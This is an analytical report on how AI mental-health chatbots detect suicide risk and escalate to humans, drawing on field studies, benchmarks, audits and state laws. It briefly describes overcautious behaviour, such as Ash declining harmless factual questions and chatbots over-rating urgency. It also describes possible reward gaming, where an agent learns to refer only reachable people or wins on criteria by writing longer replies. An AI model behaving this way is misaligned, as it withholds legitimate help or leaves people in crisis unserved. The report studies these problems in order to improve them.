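The person with the acute result had already triggered an alert at the start of the study. Clinicians phoned, emailed and texted, but got no reply. A month later, the follow-up questionnaire produced a second alert. The person again ignored the phone but answered a text, telling the clinician that they were thinking of suicide and had made concrete plans. They refused a safety plan. The clinician sent crisis resources, tried the emergency contact without success, and then asked the county's crisis service for a welfare check. Local police visited. The person denied intending to kill themselves and did not go to hospital. The county service followed up later.

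Nobody knows whether this person was already in acute danger during the month when clinicians could not reach them. Their statement to the police is also hard to interpret, because the danger may have eased or they may have been less frank with officers at the door than by text. A visit seems justified on the information the clinician had, because a stated plan and a refusal to discuss safety put the probability of crisis well above 34%, the threshold above which a welfare check was the best response in the earlier example.

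Across both phases, clinicians never reached 155 people who had triggered alerts, and did not send the police to any of them. This also seems right. Of the 75 people who completed the ASQ, one was in acute danger (1.3%, with a confidence interval reaching 7.2%). Even 7.2% is far below the 24% risk at which a welfare check became better than doing nothing. However, the people who did not answer could be at higher risk than those who did.

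Whether the alert threshold was too low for phone calls depends on what counts as a crisis. If only an acute result counts, 1.3% is below the 5% threshold for a 20-to-1 weighting of missed crises against unnecessary calls, and the service phoned far too many people. If a non-acute result also counts, 58% of the phase 2 assessments found a crisis, and the calls were well justified. Glasner and colleagues suggest putting the ASQ in the app and having clinicians phone immediately only when the result is acute. Others would receive safety-planning resources and, if they already have a therapist, coordination with that therapist. This would eliminate nearly all of the calls, but it would depend on people telling an app that they are thinking of killing themselves right now, while knowing that a call will follow. The team says the idea needs testing first.

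### What people thought of being called

Seven participants from phase 2 gave hour-long interviews, for $50 each, and spoke warmly about the experience. One said they had probably needed the call "a little" and liked the feeling that people were concerned. Another had only been talking about their past and was not in crisis, so the call counts as an unnecessary referral in this report, but they called it a little heartwarming. A third respected the app more after learning that someone was watching what they told it.

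Several interviewees were surprised when a clinician called, including some who remembered Sona's warning that this might happen. Two had assumed that any follow-up would be automated. One was uneasy about giving their emergency contacts' numbers to an unexpected caller. The interviewees suggested adding a sign-up page, separate from the terms of service, that says plainly that a clinician might call. They also suggested giving users an estimate of how soon.

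These interviews are some evidence that an unnecessary call can do very little harm, or even some good. But all seven interviewees had been willing to talk to a clinician and then to a researcher. The sample leaves out anyone who saw the missed calls and felt watched, and anyone who decided to be more careful about what they typed.

### What a low reach rate does to the threshold

With the earlier penalties (M = 20 and k = 1), the threshold k / (M × e) is 5% when the handoff resolves every crisis (e = 1). If clinicians reach only 42.4% of people but resolve every crisis among those they reach, the threshold rises to 1 / (20 × 0.424), or about 11.8%. Under this formula, the service should then stop phoning people whose chance of being in crisis is between 5% and 11.8%.

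Clinicians spend time on every alert, so it may be fairer to calculate the same study's reach rate as successful contacts per alert rather than per person. One could also count only contacts in which the person completed the assessment, since a clinician can't do much for someone who answers and hangs up.

| What counts as reaching someone in phase 2 | Rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with the person at least once | 73 of 172 people (42.4%) | 11.8% |
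| Contact after a given alert | 98 of 284 alerts (34.5%) | 14.5% |
| A completed assessment | 53 of 172 people (30.8%) | 16.2% |

All three thresholds are calculated as if people in crisis answer as often as everyone else. If they answer half as often, the 11.8% threshold rises to 23.6%. The calculation also applies the same penalty to an unanswered call as to a full conversation. If the penalty for an unanswered call is only 0.3, because it takes less of the clinician's time and is less intrusive, the average penalty for a referral falls to about 0.6 and the 11.8% threshold falls to 7%. Clinicians also do not resolve every crisis they hear about, so the true e is lower than any reach rate.

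Raising the threshold is the right response to a low reach rate only if the service can't improve the rate. Suppose 1,000 flagged people each have a 10% chance of being in crisis, and phoning them all carries a penalty of 1,000. With a reach rate of 42.4%, the calls avoid a penalty of only 848 (42.4 crises at 20 each), so the service shouldn't make them, and the 100 people in crisis get no call. With a reach rate of 70%, the calls avoid a penalty of 1,400 and 70 of the 100 get help, which is more than any adjustment to the detector could achieve for this group.

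Most of the people in the Sona data who ignored the phone went on using the app, so the obvious experiment is to bring the clinician into the chat, or to have the agent ask there whether the person would prefer a call, a text or neither. Glasner and colleagues propose having the chatbot prompt people whom clinicians can't reach. They also point out that most of the people they did reach, 18 of 25 in phase 1 and 44 of 73 in phase 2, were already getting mental health care. A call from a therapist whose number is in the person's phone might well work better than one from a stranger. The acute case shows that repeating the attempt also matters.

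A developer who trains an agent on live handoffs should be careful with these numbers. If the agent is penalized for each referral and credited only when a clinician reaches the person, it will learn to refer people who are likely to answer the phone. Such an agent would have stopped referring the person in the acute case after the first month.

### A moderator who is already in the chat

Supportiv, an American peer support service, largely avoids the problem of reaching people. Its anonymous users type what they are struggling with, and software places them in a live group chat with up to four others who have similar troubles. A trained moderator, who is not a clinician, runs each chat. An AI classifier reads the messages and alerts the moderator to possible suicide risk, and the moderator decides whether to ask, "Do you want to kill yourself right now?"

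In *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support*, Shukla, Balaji and colleagues (2026), all current or former Supportiv employees, analysed the service's chats from 2024.

| | Moderator started the risk check | Moderator did not |
|---|---|---|
| AI raised a flag | 12,602 | 14,735 |
| AI raised no flag | 1,799 | 140,666 |

Measured against moderators' decisions, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87.5%, a specificity of 90.5% and a PPV of 46%. Those decisions are a convenient but imperfect standard. A flag that a moderator wrongly dismissed counts as the AI's false alarm, and a flag that itself persuaded a moderator to ask counts as agreement. The paper's headline figure for suicidal thoughts, 3.19% of chats, is actually the share of user visits. The share of chats is about 8.5%, which makes a PPV of 46% easier to achieve.

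In 81% of the cases that turned out to involve active suicidal thoughts, the classifier flagged the chat before the moderator acted. On average, the moderator asked the question 71 seconds after the flag in cases of active thoughts and 80 seconds after it in cases of passive thoughts. Supportiv's moderator was already talking with the person, while Sona's clinicians took 11 minutes to make a first attempt to reach them, which usually failed.

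This makes a false alarm less harmful. When a Supportiv moderator gets a needless flag, they look at a message in a conversation they are already following, and the user never finds out. If that takes 30 seconds, the 14,735 flags that moderators did not act on took about 123 hours of work over the year. A ten-minute phone call for each would have taken nearly 2,500 hours and interrupted users who, in the moderator's view, did not need it. If a call has a penalty of 1 and a glance has a penalty of 0.02, a service that would accept 20 needless calls to catch one crisis should accept 1,000 needless glances. Cerebral's silent review had the same advantage.

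Having a moderator also makes the classifier's misses less harmful, because the moderator may notice the crisis unaided, as happened 1,799 times. If moderators would catch half of the crises that the AI overlooks, the penalty for an AI miss falls from 20 to 10, and the acceptable number of needless glances falls from 1,000 to 500. That still favours flagging very freely until moderators stop paying attention, and about one chat in six already contained a flag.

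False alarms matter less at Supportiv, but it has to pay a moderator for all of its roughly 169,000 chats, whereas Sona needed clinicians only when an alert came in. A general-purpose chatbot with a billion users could not put a person in every conversation, but it could put one in the small share where its classifier detects some risk. The moderator would then be a second stage between the software and the phone call.

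Supportiv is weakest at the next step, when the users at highest risk leave a human moderator and have to contact outside help themselves. If a user says yes, or can't promise to stay safe for 24 hours, the moderator starts a referral, which takes the user out of the group and to a page of links to crisis lines and emergency services. Moderators did this for 5,472 users, on average about four minutes after the last assessment question, and often kept talking with the user in the meantime. Shukla and colleagues did not follow these users after the referral, and because the service is anonymous, nobody can phone to check on them.

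### Where other services send people

*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 299 users of the chatbot Ash. Ash's safety classifiers flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions, and clinicians who reviewed them afterwards agreed that all 76 deserved escalation. Ash escalated by pointing people to resources, and it did not hand any of the 76 sessions over to a human. The study excluded people with active suicidal thoughts at the outset, so it can't show how Ash would do with those who most need a human.

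The crisis resources an app offers may not work. In *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, three raters gave apps between 2 and 6 points out of 13 for how well they connected users with hotlines and emergency services. Wysa did best, with two hotlines and one-tap dialling. Ash sent users to an outside directory that showed which lines were open. Youper put shortened links in the chat, some of which did nothing when tapped. One set off a browser security warning, and another led to Wikipedia's list of crisis lines. An agent that escalates at the right moment could still have an e of zero if its link is dead.

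Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, has an on-screen button for calling emergency services or a crisis line, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). During its clinical trial, staff also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, according to the summary in the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. A company that copies the chatbot without these staff should not expect the same safety record.

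Schools can reach people more easily because they know who their students are and how to contact their families. On the school app Sonar, students text with human coaches while AI suggests replies and flags concerns (Education Week, 2026). On Alongside, another school app, students talk to a chatbot that alerts school staff when a conversation turns to high-risk topics. By the company's own figures, reported in EdSurge's *Students' AI Chats Reveal Their Largest Stressors* (2025), 2% of conversations involved such topics. About 38% of the students in those conversations disclosed suicidal thoughts, which in many cases the school had not known about.

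When testers simulated crises in both apps, a trained person was on the phone to the test account's guardian within 15 minutes, according to Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens*. In *AI Mental Health Apps*, the organisation, which reviews technology for families, attributes the two apps' better ratings to how they use people rather than to better software. Fifteen minutes is impressive, but guardians in a test expect a call, whereas real parents may be at work.

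A crisis line in India avoids the need for a handoff by having a human counsellor handle each chat from start to finish. Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, studied its counsellors, who answer people on WhatsApp and can ask an AI "copilot" to draft a reply, then decide what to send. Of 56 counsellors who answered a survey, 55 found the copilot helpful, and four in five said it made them more efficient, so the arrangement might let scarce staff help more people. They disagreed about how useful it was for suicide and self-harm, which 20% named as the cases where it helped most and 14% as those where it helped least. When counsellors rewrote a draft substantially, the most common change was to remove a question, often to let the person talk first.

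Even there, people were not always sure that a human was present. Clients suspected AI in 1.5% of the conversations that involved none, and the monthly rate tripled between June 2024 and March 2025. Of the clients who raised the suspicion, 21.5% said they would rather talk to a human. Some of Sona's participants had also expected only an automated response. A clinician who takes over from a chatbot by text will therefore have to convince some people that they are now talking to a human. Phone calls have a low answer rate, but they make this clear when someone picks up.

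## How often do current systems err, and how can missed crises be counted?

Supportiv could count some of its classifier's misses because a moderator followed every chat. Most chatbots have no human in the conversation, so the most detailed evidence on their errors comes from tests with invented users. Clinicians decide in advance what counts as a good response to each of these users.

### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

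*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the AI data company Scale AI, tested 25 language models on 718 short conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. For each conversation, they also wrote about ten criteria for a good reply, mostly by rewriting a language model's draft. A panel of three language models then checked each reply against these criteria. The best model met 88% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71%.

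Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported for TIME that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to resources. The finding behind this is narrower. In 36,337 conversations, a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis. In 35.3% of those, its final reply then missed at least one step that the clinicians had asked for, such as naming a specific crisis service. When Rein and colleagues read a random 200 of these incomplete responses, most of them did point the person towards human help. Applying the proportions in that sample to all the recognised crises gives roughly this breakdown:

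| Response to a crisis that the model recognised | Share |
|---|---|
| Took every resource step the clinicians asked for | 64.7% |
| Missed a step, but pointed to human help in the final reply | 28.9% |
| Missed a step, and pointed to human help only in an earlier reply | 4.4% |
| Never pointed to human help | 1.9% |

A model that recognised a crisis failed to suggest any human help about 2% of the time, or between 1% and 3.4% allowing for the small sample. That rate would still affect many people on a service with a billion users, but it is far below 35%.

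Failures to recognise the crisis are harder to count. The models failed at least one recognition criterion in about a third of their conversations, but some of those replies were probably fine, because the guidelines did not specify whether a reply had to name the danger or could just act on it. The weakest model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, clearly did overlook crises. It met all the recognition criteria in only 15% of its conversations.

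A model that overlooks crises needs training cases in which the crisis is hidden. The penalty in these cases should depend on the person's true state, because a penalty based only on the transcript can discourage the model from asking questions that would reveal a crisis. A larger penalty for failing to refer people the model already considers suicidal would change little, because the people it overlooks are not among them.

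A model can also recognise a crisis and still respond weakly. Rein and colleagues showed 22 models their own replies that had failed a criterion, each paired with a reply to the same conversation that met it. The models could usually pick the reply that met the criterion when told what it was, but usually chose their own when asked only which reply was better. Such cases accounted for 85% of the weight that the models had lost, while cases where a model could not tell the replies apart accounted for 4%.

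More practice at recognising crises would therefore probably not improve these models much. Their developers would have to change which replies earn the higher reward. For example, they could reduce the penalty for an unresolved crisis more when a reply names a service the person can use right now than when it vaguely suggests seeking help.

The models may sometimes be right, however. In total, 39% of their explanations about missing resources were arguments that leaving the step out was better, and the experiment can't determine whether the models or the clinicians have better clinical judgement. Style also accounted for part of the preference. The models chose the alternative 10% of the time when a clinician had edited it, but 34% of the time when another model had written it.

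Rewarding the number of criteria met would also favor longer replies, which tended to meet more of them. The top model wrote a median of 747 words, against 320 for the models overall. It fell from first place to seventh after an adjustment for length. That adjustment may be too harsh, because a safety plan takes space, but someone in a crisis may not read 747 words.

Neither change to the reward would help if a separate filter blocks the reply. Claude Fable 5 returned no reply in 7.5% of attempts. The rate was 34% for conversations where a person was becoming increasingly agitated, but under 1% for those about planning a suicide. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model. A test that counts every refusal as safe would have scored these empty replies as successes.

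*DistressBench* can't measure unnecessary referrals, because 714 of its 718 conversations call for some kind of resource. A model that recommended a crisis line to everyone would not be penalized. OpenAI similarly says that mental-health tests in general have mostly focused on emergencies.

VERA-MH, which the mental health company Spring Health launched with partners in October 2025, also concentrates on suicide risk. One language model plays characters designed by clinicians, and another grades the chatbot's side of the conversation on five dimensions. A validation study led by Bentley, of Spring Health, compares the automated grades with clinicians' grades. Rein and colleagues report that a 2026 working paper by several of VERA-MH's developers found the same gap between recognising a crisis and acting on it, using different conversations, criteria and judges. The gap is therefore less likely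 to be a quirk of one set of criteria.

Newer models seem to handle crises better. The research organisation Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 model versions released from May 2024 to July 2026. Recent models connected users with human support much more often than older ones and almost never encouraged suicide. They still struggled with less obvious situations, such as a request for a story whose details suggest it is about the user's own suicide. Transluce also had access to the developers' consumer apps and found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer than the bare models most researchers test.

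### Errors in both directions

A test can count both kinds of error if it includes people who do not need urgent care as well as people who do. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on OpenAI's consumer health service in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 medical cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. ChatGPT Health had to choose between monitoring at home, a doctor within weeks, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and the emergency department. Its choice was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%). It was too urgent in 83 of 128 responses to cases that could have been monitored at home (65%), though ChatGPT Health never recommended the emergency department for these cases.

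The 52% figure comes from 64 responses about either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, so it has little bearing on mental health. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in four textbook emergencies, such as a stroke.

The study's results on suicidal thoughts are more relevant here. A banner linking to 988 appeared for only 4 of 14 written cases. In one case, a man had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 versions of his case without laboratory results, and in none of the 16 that added normal results. The chatbot recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours every time, which the physicians considered acceptable. The failure was therefore in the banner's trigger, not the judgement of urgency. If a separate system triggers the banner, as at some other companies, no change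 to the chatbot's reward would fix the failure.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six other models and varied how the patient wrote and how the model had to answer. On the four emergency cases, the error rate depended heavily on the format:

| Patient's wording | Form of the answer | Emergencies given a less urgent answer |
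|---|---|---|
| Original | A letter, with an explanation and a confidence score | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Everyday language | Free text | 50% |
| Everyday language | One letter only | 21% |

On these cases, the judges placed every wrong free-text answer in the 24-to-48-hour category. Often the advice had been to get seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a home test was high or the person could not do one. Across all the cases, 60% of free-text answers made the urgency depend on information the model did not yet have. Scoring only the first message treats such an answer as a final decision, though it may begin the kind of exchange in which asking first is the best policy. The study can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it, because the models wrote a new answer for each format.

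*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of both errors in psychiatry. Each chatbot read 112 messages describing problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders, and rated the urgency of each message on a four-level scale.

| Correct level | Choice was not urgent enough | Choice was too urgent |
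|---|---|---|
| Routine care | Not possible | 54% |
| Assessment within a week | 0% | 80% |
| Assessment within 24 to 48 hours | 0% | 48% |
| Immediate assessment | 5.5% | Not possible |

Of the 786 errors, 763 were in the cautious direction. The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases more. All the chatbots ranked the cases in a similar order and differed mainly in their thresholds between urgency levels. When Weilnhammer and colleagues shifted each chatbot's levels by a fixed rule, accuracy improved without reducing sensitivity to emergencies. They checked the rule on reworded messages about the same cases, so it might do less well on new cases.

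A developer could therefore reduce unnecessary referrals without adding to these chatbots' knowledge of psychiatry, but could not base the threshold on the chatbots' stated confidence. Stated confidence was high in 96% of answers, including all 23 that missed an emergency.

All of these tests are small compared with live use. Sona's classifier flagged every case of active suicidal thoughts in its test on the CRADLE dialogues, but there were only 58 such cases. A classifier that misses 2% of crises would have a 31% chance of flagging all 58, and one that misses 5% would have about a one in 20 chance. Sona's classifier also raised 2 false alarms among 309 ordinary dialogues. If 500 people in every 100,000 are in crisis, that rate would produce about 640 false alarms, so fewer than half of the flags would be right even if the classifier missed no crises.

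### Why misses go uncounted

Once a system is in use, clinicians normally look only at the conversations it flags, so the system's own decisions determine which cases ever get a correct label. This is called selective labelling. The service can calculate what share of the people it flagged were in crisis (PPV), but not what share of the people in crisis it flagged (sensitivity), because it doesn't know how many of the unflagged people were in crisis.

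A service that counts only the missed crises it hears about, for example through a relative's complaint, is likely to overestimate its system's sensitivity. Suppose 500 people are in crisis, the system catches 400, and the service later hears about 20 of the 100 it missed. The service will count 420 crises and report a sensitivity of 95%, although the true figure is 80%.

A system that also learns from these labels can become increasingly confident in a mistake. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and 8% of people who write in a certain indirect way are in crisis. The system starts with an estimate of 10% for this group, weighted as ten past cases, and updates it after each referral. If the first eleven people it refers are not in crisis, its estimate falls to 1 in 21, or 4.8%, and it stops referring the group. The chance of such a run is about 40%. After that, nobody from the group gets a label,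 so the estimate never recovers.

If the early cases had made the estimate too high instead, the system would have kept referring people, and the new labels would have brought the estimate back down towards 8%. Underestimates aren't corrected this way, so the errors that remain are mostly missed crises. Testing the system on its recent referrals would not reveal the problem, because those referrals no longer include anyone from this group.

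### The audit of 20,000 Ash conversations

Stamatis and colleagues tried to find the crises that Ash missed in live use. Ash's classifier can bring up a banner with crisis resources, and the chatbot can also mention a crisis line in its reply. A separate judge model screened 20,000 randomly chosen conversations from users who had agreed to research use. Two psychologists then read the conversations that the judge model had flagged for possible suicide risk or self-harm but the classifier had not.

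| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations the judge model flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, the classifier had caught | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Left for psychologists to review | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Psychologists confirmed risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Person received no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A flag required one of four votes in September and three in December, so the totals combine results from a broad search and a narrow one.

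Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, which is 3 out of 800. But the 800 include 264 conversations in which the psychologists found no risk, and a system can't miss a crisis that isn't there. Without them, 536 remain: the 456 that the classifier caught and the 80 that the psychologists confirmed. Three different questions then have three different answers:

| Question | Calculation | Result |
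|---|---|---|
| How many of the judge model's flags ended in a confirmed failure? | 3 of 800 | 0.38% |
| How many people at risk received no crisis resources? | 3 of 536 | 0.56% |
| How many people at risk did the classifier miss? | 80 of 536 | 14.9% |

The last two results assume that all 456 conversations the classifier flagged involved risk, but no psychologist checked them. If only half did, the results would rise to 1.0% and 26%.

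The gap between 0.56% and 14.9% is good evidence for having two layers. In 77 of the 80 conversations that the classifier missed, Ash itself mentioned crisis resources. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and its urgency. The classifier did not flag the symbols on their own, but Ash interpreted them correctly and offered help. A company that bought only the classifier should expect a miss rate closer to 14.9%.

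All three failures concerned self-harm, not suicide. In one, the user wrote only "SH" in the last message. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact another person but did not give a number; this report counts that as an escalation. In the third, Ash talked the user through an urge to cut themselves, and the user later left grateful feedback.

The counts of 3 and 80 are nevertheless lower bounds, because nobody reviewed the 19,200 conversations that the judge model did not flag. If one in 1,000 of these involved someone at risk who received no resources, there would be about 19 more failures, and the 0.56% would rise to 4%. The judge model and the classifier may also miss the same people, since both rely on signs of risk in the text. If the judge model was given Ash's replies as well as the user's messages, a reply that mentioned 988 would have made the conversation easier to flag, so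 the failures in which Ash offered nothing would be the hardest to find.

The percentages are very probably too low for the same reasons, though they are not strict lower bounds. The classifier may have caught some people whom the judge model overlooked, and adding them to the 536 would pull both rates down. Counting them would also allow a rough estimate of how many people both systems missed:

missed by both ≈ (found only by the judge model × found only by the classifier) / found by both.

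If the classifier had found another 100 people at risk, the estimate would be 80 × 100 / 456, or about 18. This assumes the two systems miss people independently. If both often miss people who use indirect wording, the true number is higher.

The audit did not count unnecessary referrals, but another test in the same paper suggests that Ash makes many. Stamatis and colleagues asked Ash, without its classifier, 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had rated for risk. Ash directly answered only 5% of the very low-risk questions, such as which state has the highest suicide rate, while GPT-5 directly answered all of them. They describe Ash's answers as better matched to risk, which is fair for the dangerous questions, but its caution on the harmless ones looks like the result of a very low threshold. Declining to answer is not always a referral, but it makes information harder to get for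 students, journalists and worried relatives.

### Sampling the unflagged conversations

The remedy for selective labelling is to have people read a random sample of the conversations the system did not flag. This is difficult because misses are rare. In the earlier example, the system flagged 3,460 of 100,000 conversations and missed 25 crises among the other 96,540. A reviewer who read 3,000 of those at random would find fewer than one miss on average, and would find none nearly half the time.

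A reviewer's time is better spent reading a larger share of the suspicious conversations, as long as every conversation has some chance of being selected. Each miss found then counts as one divided by its conversation's chance of selection. Suppose 5,000 unflagged conversations have risk scores just below the threshold and contain 20 of the 25 misses. The service reads half of them, so each miss it finds there counts as two. It also reads 500 of the other 91,540 unflagged conversations, where each miss counts as about 183. It would typically find ten misses among the 5,000 and none among the rest, which gives an estimate of 20.

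That estimate is close to the truth, but the service could not be sure of it. With no missed crises found in 500 conversations, the miss rate could still be as high as 0.6% (the usual 95% limit, 3 divided by 500), which would mean up to 550 more missed crises in the second group. To rule out more than 25, the service would have to read about 11,000 conversations and find no missed crises. At a minute each, this would take about 180 hours. A large company can easily spare that much staff time, but a small charity may not be able to.

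A judge model can do the first reading much more cheaply, as one did for Ash, but people then need to read a random sample of what it cleared. Otherwise, any crises it misses will go uncounted, as the classifier's misses would have.

### When raters disagree

Reviewers must also judge whether each possible miss was a real crisis, and even a small error rate can produce more false misses than real ones. Suppose a reviewer wrongly sees a crisis in one of every 1,000 ordinary conversations. Reading all 96,540 unflagged conversations would then add about 97 false misses to the 25 real ones. Requiring two reviewers to agree would remove nearly all the false ones if their mistakes were independent. But if each recognises 80% of real crises, both would recognise only 16 of the 25. It is better to have a third reviewer settle disagreements, as in the Ash audit, where the two psychologists agreed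 on 97% of the conversations.

Agreement between clinicians is usually lower. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, two clinicians reading the same psychiatric case chose the same level of urgency 63% of the time, and they agreed less about the two middle levels than about the extremes. Cases at the middle levels are also the closest to most escalation thresholds, so some of the chatbots' apparent errors on them may be reasonable differences of opinion.

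Clinicians' agreement depends heavily on what they are asked. When Rein and colleagues asked three clinicians about specific criteria for a final reply, all three agreed on 75% of the criteria. When the same clinicians judged whether individual replies were safe, or fit to send, their agreement was barely better than chance, and the researchers withdrew that analysis. Auditors should therefore ask about things they can point to in the text, such as whether the person mentioned wanting to die and whether the chatbot offered a way to reach someone.

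Common measures of agreement can mislead when almost every answer is the same. Clinicians gave the same verdict on 93% of criteria about disclaimers, such as a reminder that the chatbot is not a clinician. But their kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.27 because hardly any reply met these criteria. Missed crises are even rarer, so an audit should report raw counts of agreement along with kappa.

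The two judge models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used also gave different verdicts on 11.5% of free-text answers in everyday language. In a deliberately difficult sample of 24 answers, they agreed on only 13. A physician then reviewed 15 contested answers and agreed every time with at least one judge model about what the chatbot had literally recommended. But the physician's own view of the right urgency fell within the benchmark's accepted range for only 6 of them, so the benchmark's answers were a larger source of disagreement than the judge models' reading of the chatbot's advice.

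Replacing all three of *DistressBench*'s judges with different models lowered the scores by 4.5 percentage points on average but hardly changed the ranking of the 25 models tested. Judge models are therefore more trustworthy for comparing two versions of an agent than for estimating how many crises either one misses. A service that needs that estimate, for example to check a limit on misses, should first calibrate its judge model against clinicians.

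### Separate results for groups and for indirect wording

A high overall sensitivity can hide a group whose crises the system often misses. In the example with 500 crises and 25 misses, suppose 50 of the 500 people hint at their thoughts without stating them, and the system misses 20 of those 50 but only 5 of the other 450. Its sensitivity would be 95% overall but 60% for the people who hint.

A difference in this direction is likely. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that every model they tested handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test by the company Mpathic with 300 role-played conversations about suicide, in which models generally handled explicit risk better than less clear cases. They did even worse on eating disorders, where people may present a dangerous habit as discipline or fitness.

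Small samples make such differences easy to miss. With 50 crises in a group, a measured sensitivity of 60% is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 46% to 72%. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference in the urgency ChatGPT Health assigned to Black and white patients. This is weak evidence of equal treatment, because their data were compatible with the system underestimating urgency for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points less often to 14 points more often than for white patients.

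Groups can also get equal scores because the test leaves out what differs between them. The models in *DistressBench* scored almost the same with teenagers as with adults, but Rein and colleagues point out that the criteria did not cover the resources specific to minors. A school service would have to add criteria for these itself, for example by checking whether the agent suggests an adult the student trusts when the danger is at home.

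## How do liability and law shift the threshold?

A company that runs a chatbot mostly considers the costs it expects to bear itself. It can be sued over a missed crisis, but an unnecessary referral mainly burdens the user, the crisis line or the police, who seldom charge the company for it.

Suppose every referral costs society $200, counting the user's distress and the counsellor's time, and every missed crisis costs $4,000. The threshold k / M is then 200 / 4,000, or 5%. The company pays only $20 of the $200. A missed crisis has a one in 5,000 chance of leading to a lawsuit that costs the company $10 million, so each one costs it $2,000 on average. The company's own threshold is therefore 20 / 2,000, or 1%. It escalates too readily, even though it pays only half the cost of a missed crisis, because it pays only a tenth of the cost of a referral.

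In the earlier bell-curve example, lowering the threshold from 5% to 1% raises referrals from about 1,190 to about 2,950 per 100,000 conversations. The system finds 39 more people in crisis and makes about 1,730 more unnecessary referrals. The company gains about $42,000 and society loses about $200,000.

Liability can also distort the choice of response. In the earlier table, showing a hotline number prevented 0.5% of the harm from a crisis and a clinician's call prevented 8.5%. If a court accepts the hotline number as an adequate response, showing it removes most of the company's legal risk, and the company has little financial reason to pay for the call.

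### Reasons to escalate less

Other private costs raise the threshold. If the company employs the clinicians and each call costs it $150, its threshold is $150 / $2,000, or 7.5%. If one in ten of the people called also cancels a subscription worth $200, the threshold rises to 8.5%. A company could therefore show hotline numbers far too often and phone people too rarely.

A company may also fear that an alert nobody acts on will look worse in court than no alert, because the log proves that the company was warned. Suppose an undetected crisis costs the company $2,000 on average, and a crisis it flagged but did not resolve costs $6,000. If clinicians reach 42.4% of people, as Sona's did in its second phase, and resolve every crisis among those they reach, each flagged crisis still costs the company an average of $3,456 (57.6% of $6,000), so flagging nobody would be cheaper. At these costs,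 flagging saves money only when the handoff resolves more than two-thirds of crises.

A legal duty to detect can correct this by penalizing failure to look. Most of the new American state laws take roughly that approach.

### Crisis protocols in state law

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's, California's and Hawaii's were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all twelve require a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis resources. Only Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a procedure for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis.

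California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars operators from offering a companion chatbot without a published protocol, which must include a message referring users to a hotline or text line if they express suicidal thoughts. Its definition of a companion chatbot is broad enough to cover many general-purpose chatbots. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law does not require a handoff to a human and sets no penalty for showing the message to someone who did not need it.

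This penalty depends on what the user writes. The earlier sections showed that such a penalty can teach an agent not to ask about suicide, and the company has the same incentive. A user who only hints at suicidal thoughts may never trigger the duty unless a direct question draws out a more explicit statement.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referral messages they issued. The count will not show how many crises a system missed or how many of the messages were unnecessary. A company that wants to look careful can raise the count by lowering the referral threshold.

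Oregon's law goes further. The enrolled text from the Oregon Legislature requires a referral to 988, or optionally to a youth line for users under 25. If the person continues to express suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must provide additional intervention, designed by the operator using clinical best practices. This could be a call from a clinician, but the law does not require one. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) notes that Oregon, Washington and California all let individuals sue. The law firm Baker Botts expects such suits to move companies from "monitor and respond" to "prevent or pay", and suggests they check who would be liable under their contracts when detection fails.

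### Adam's Law and the bill that required a human

In September 2026 California added stronger rules for children, named after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old who died in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. The rules take effect in July 2027. An operator that determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct way to connect to 988 or a similar line, or do both (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

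The California Senate press release *A Victory for Children* describes provisions that require operators to notify a parent when there is a credible threat. Under the final text, however, an operator can avoid notifying anyone by offering a connection to 988. The operator must notify a parent, where practicable, only once it knows from the conversations that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves.

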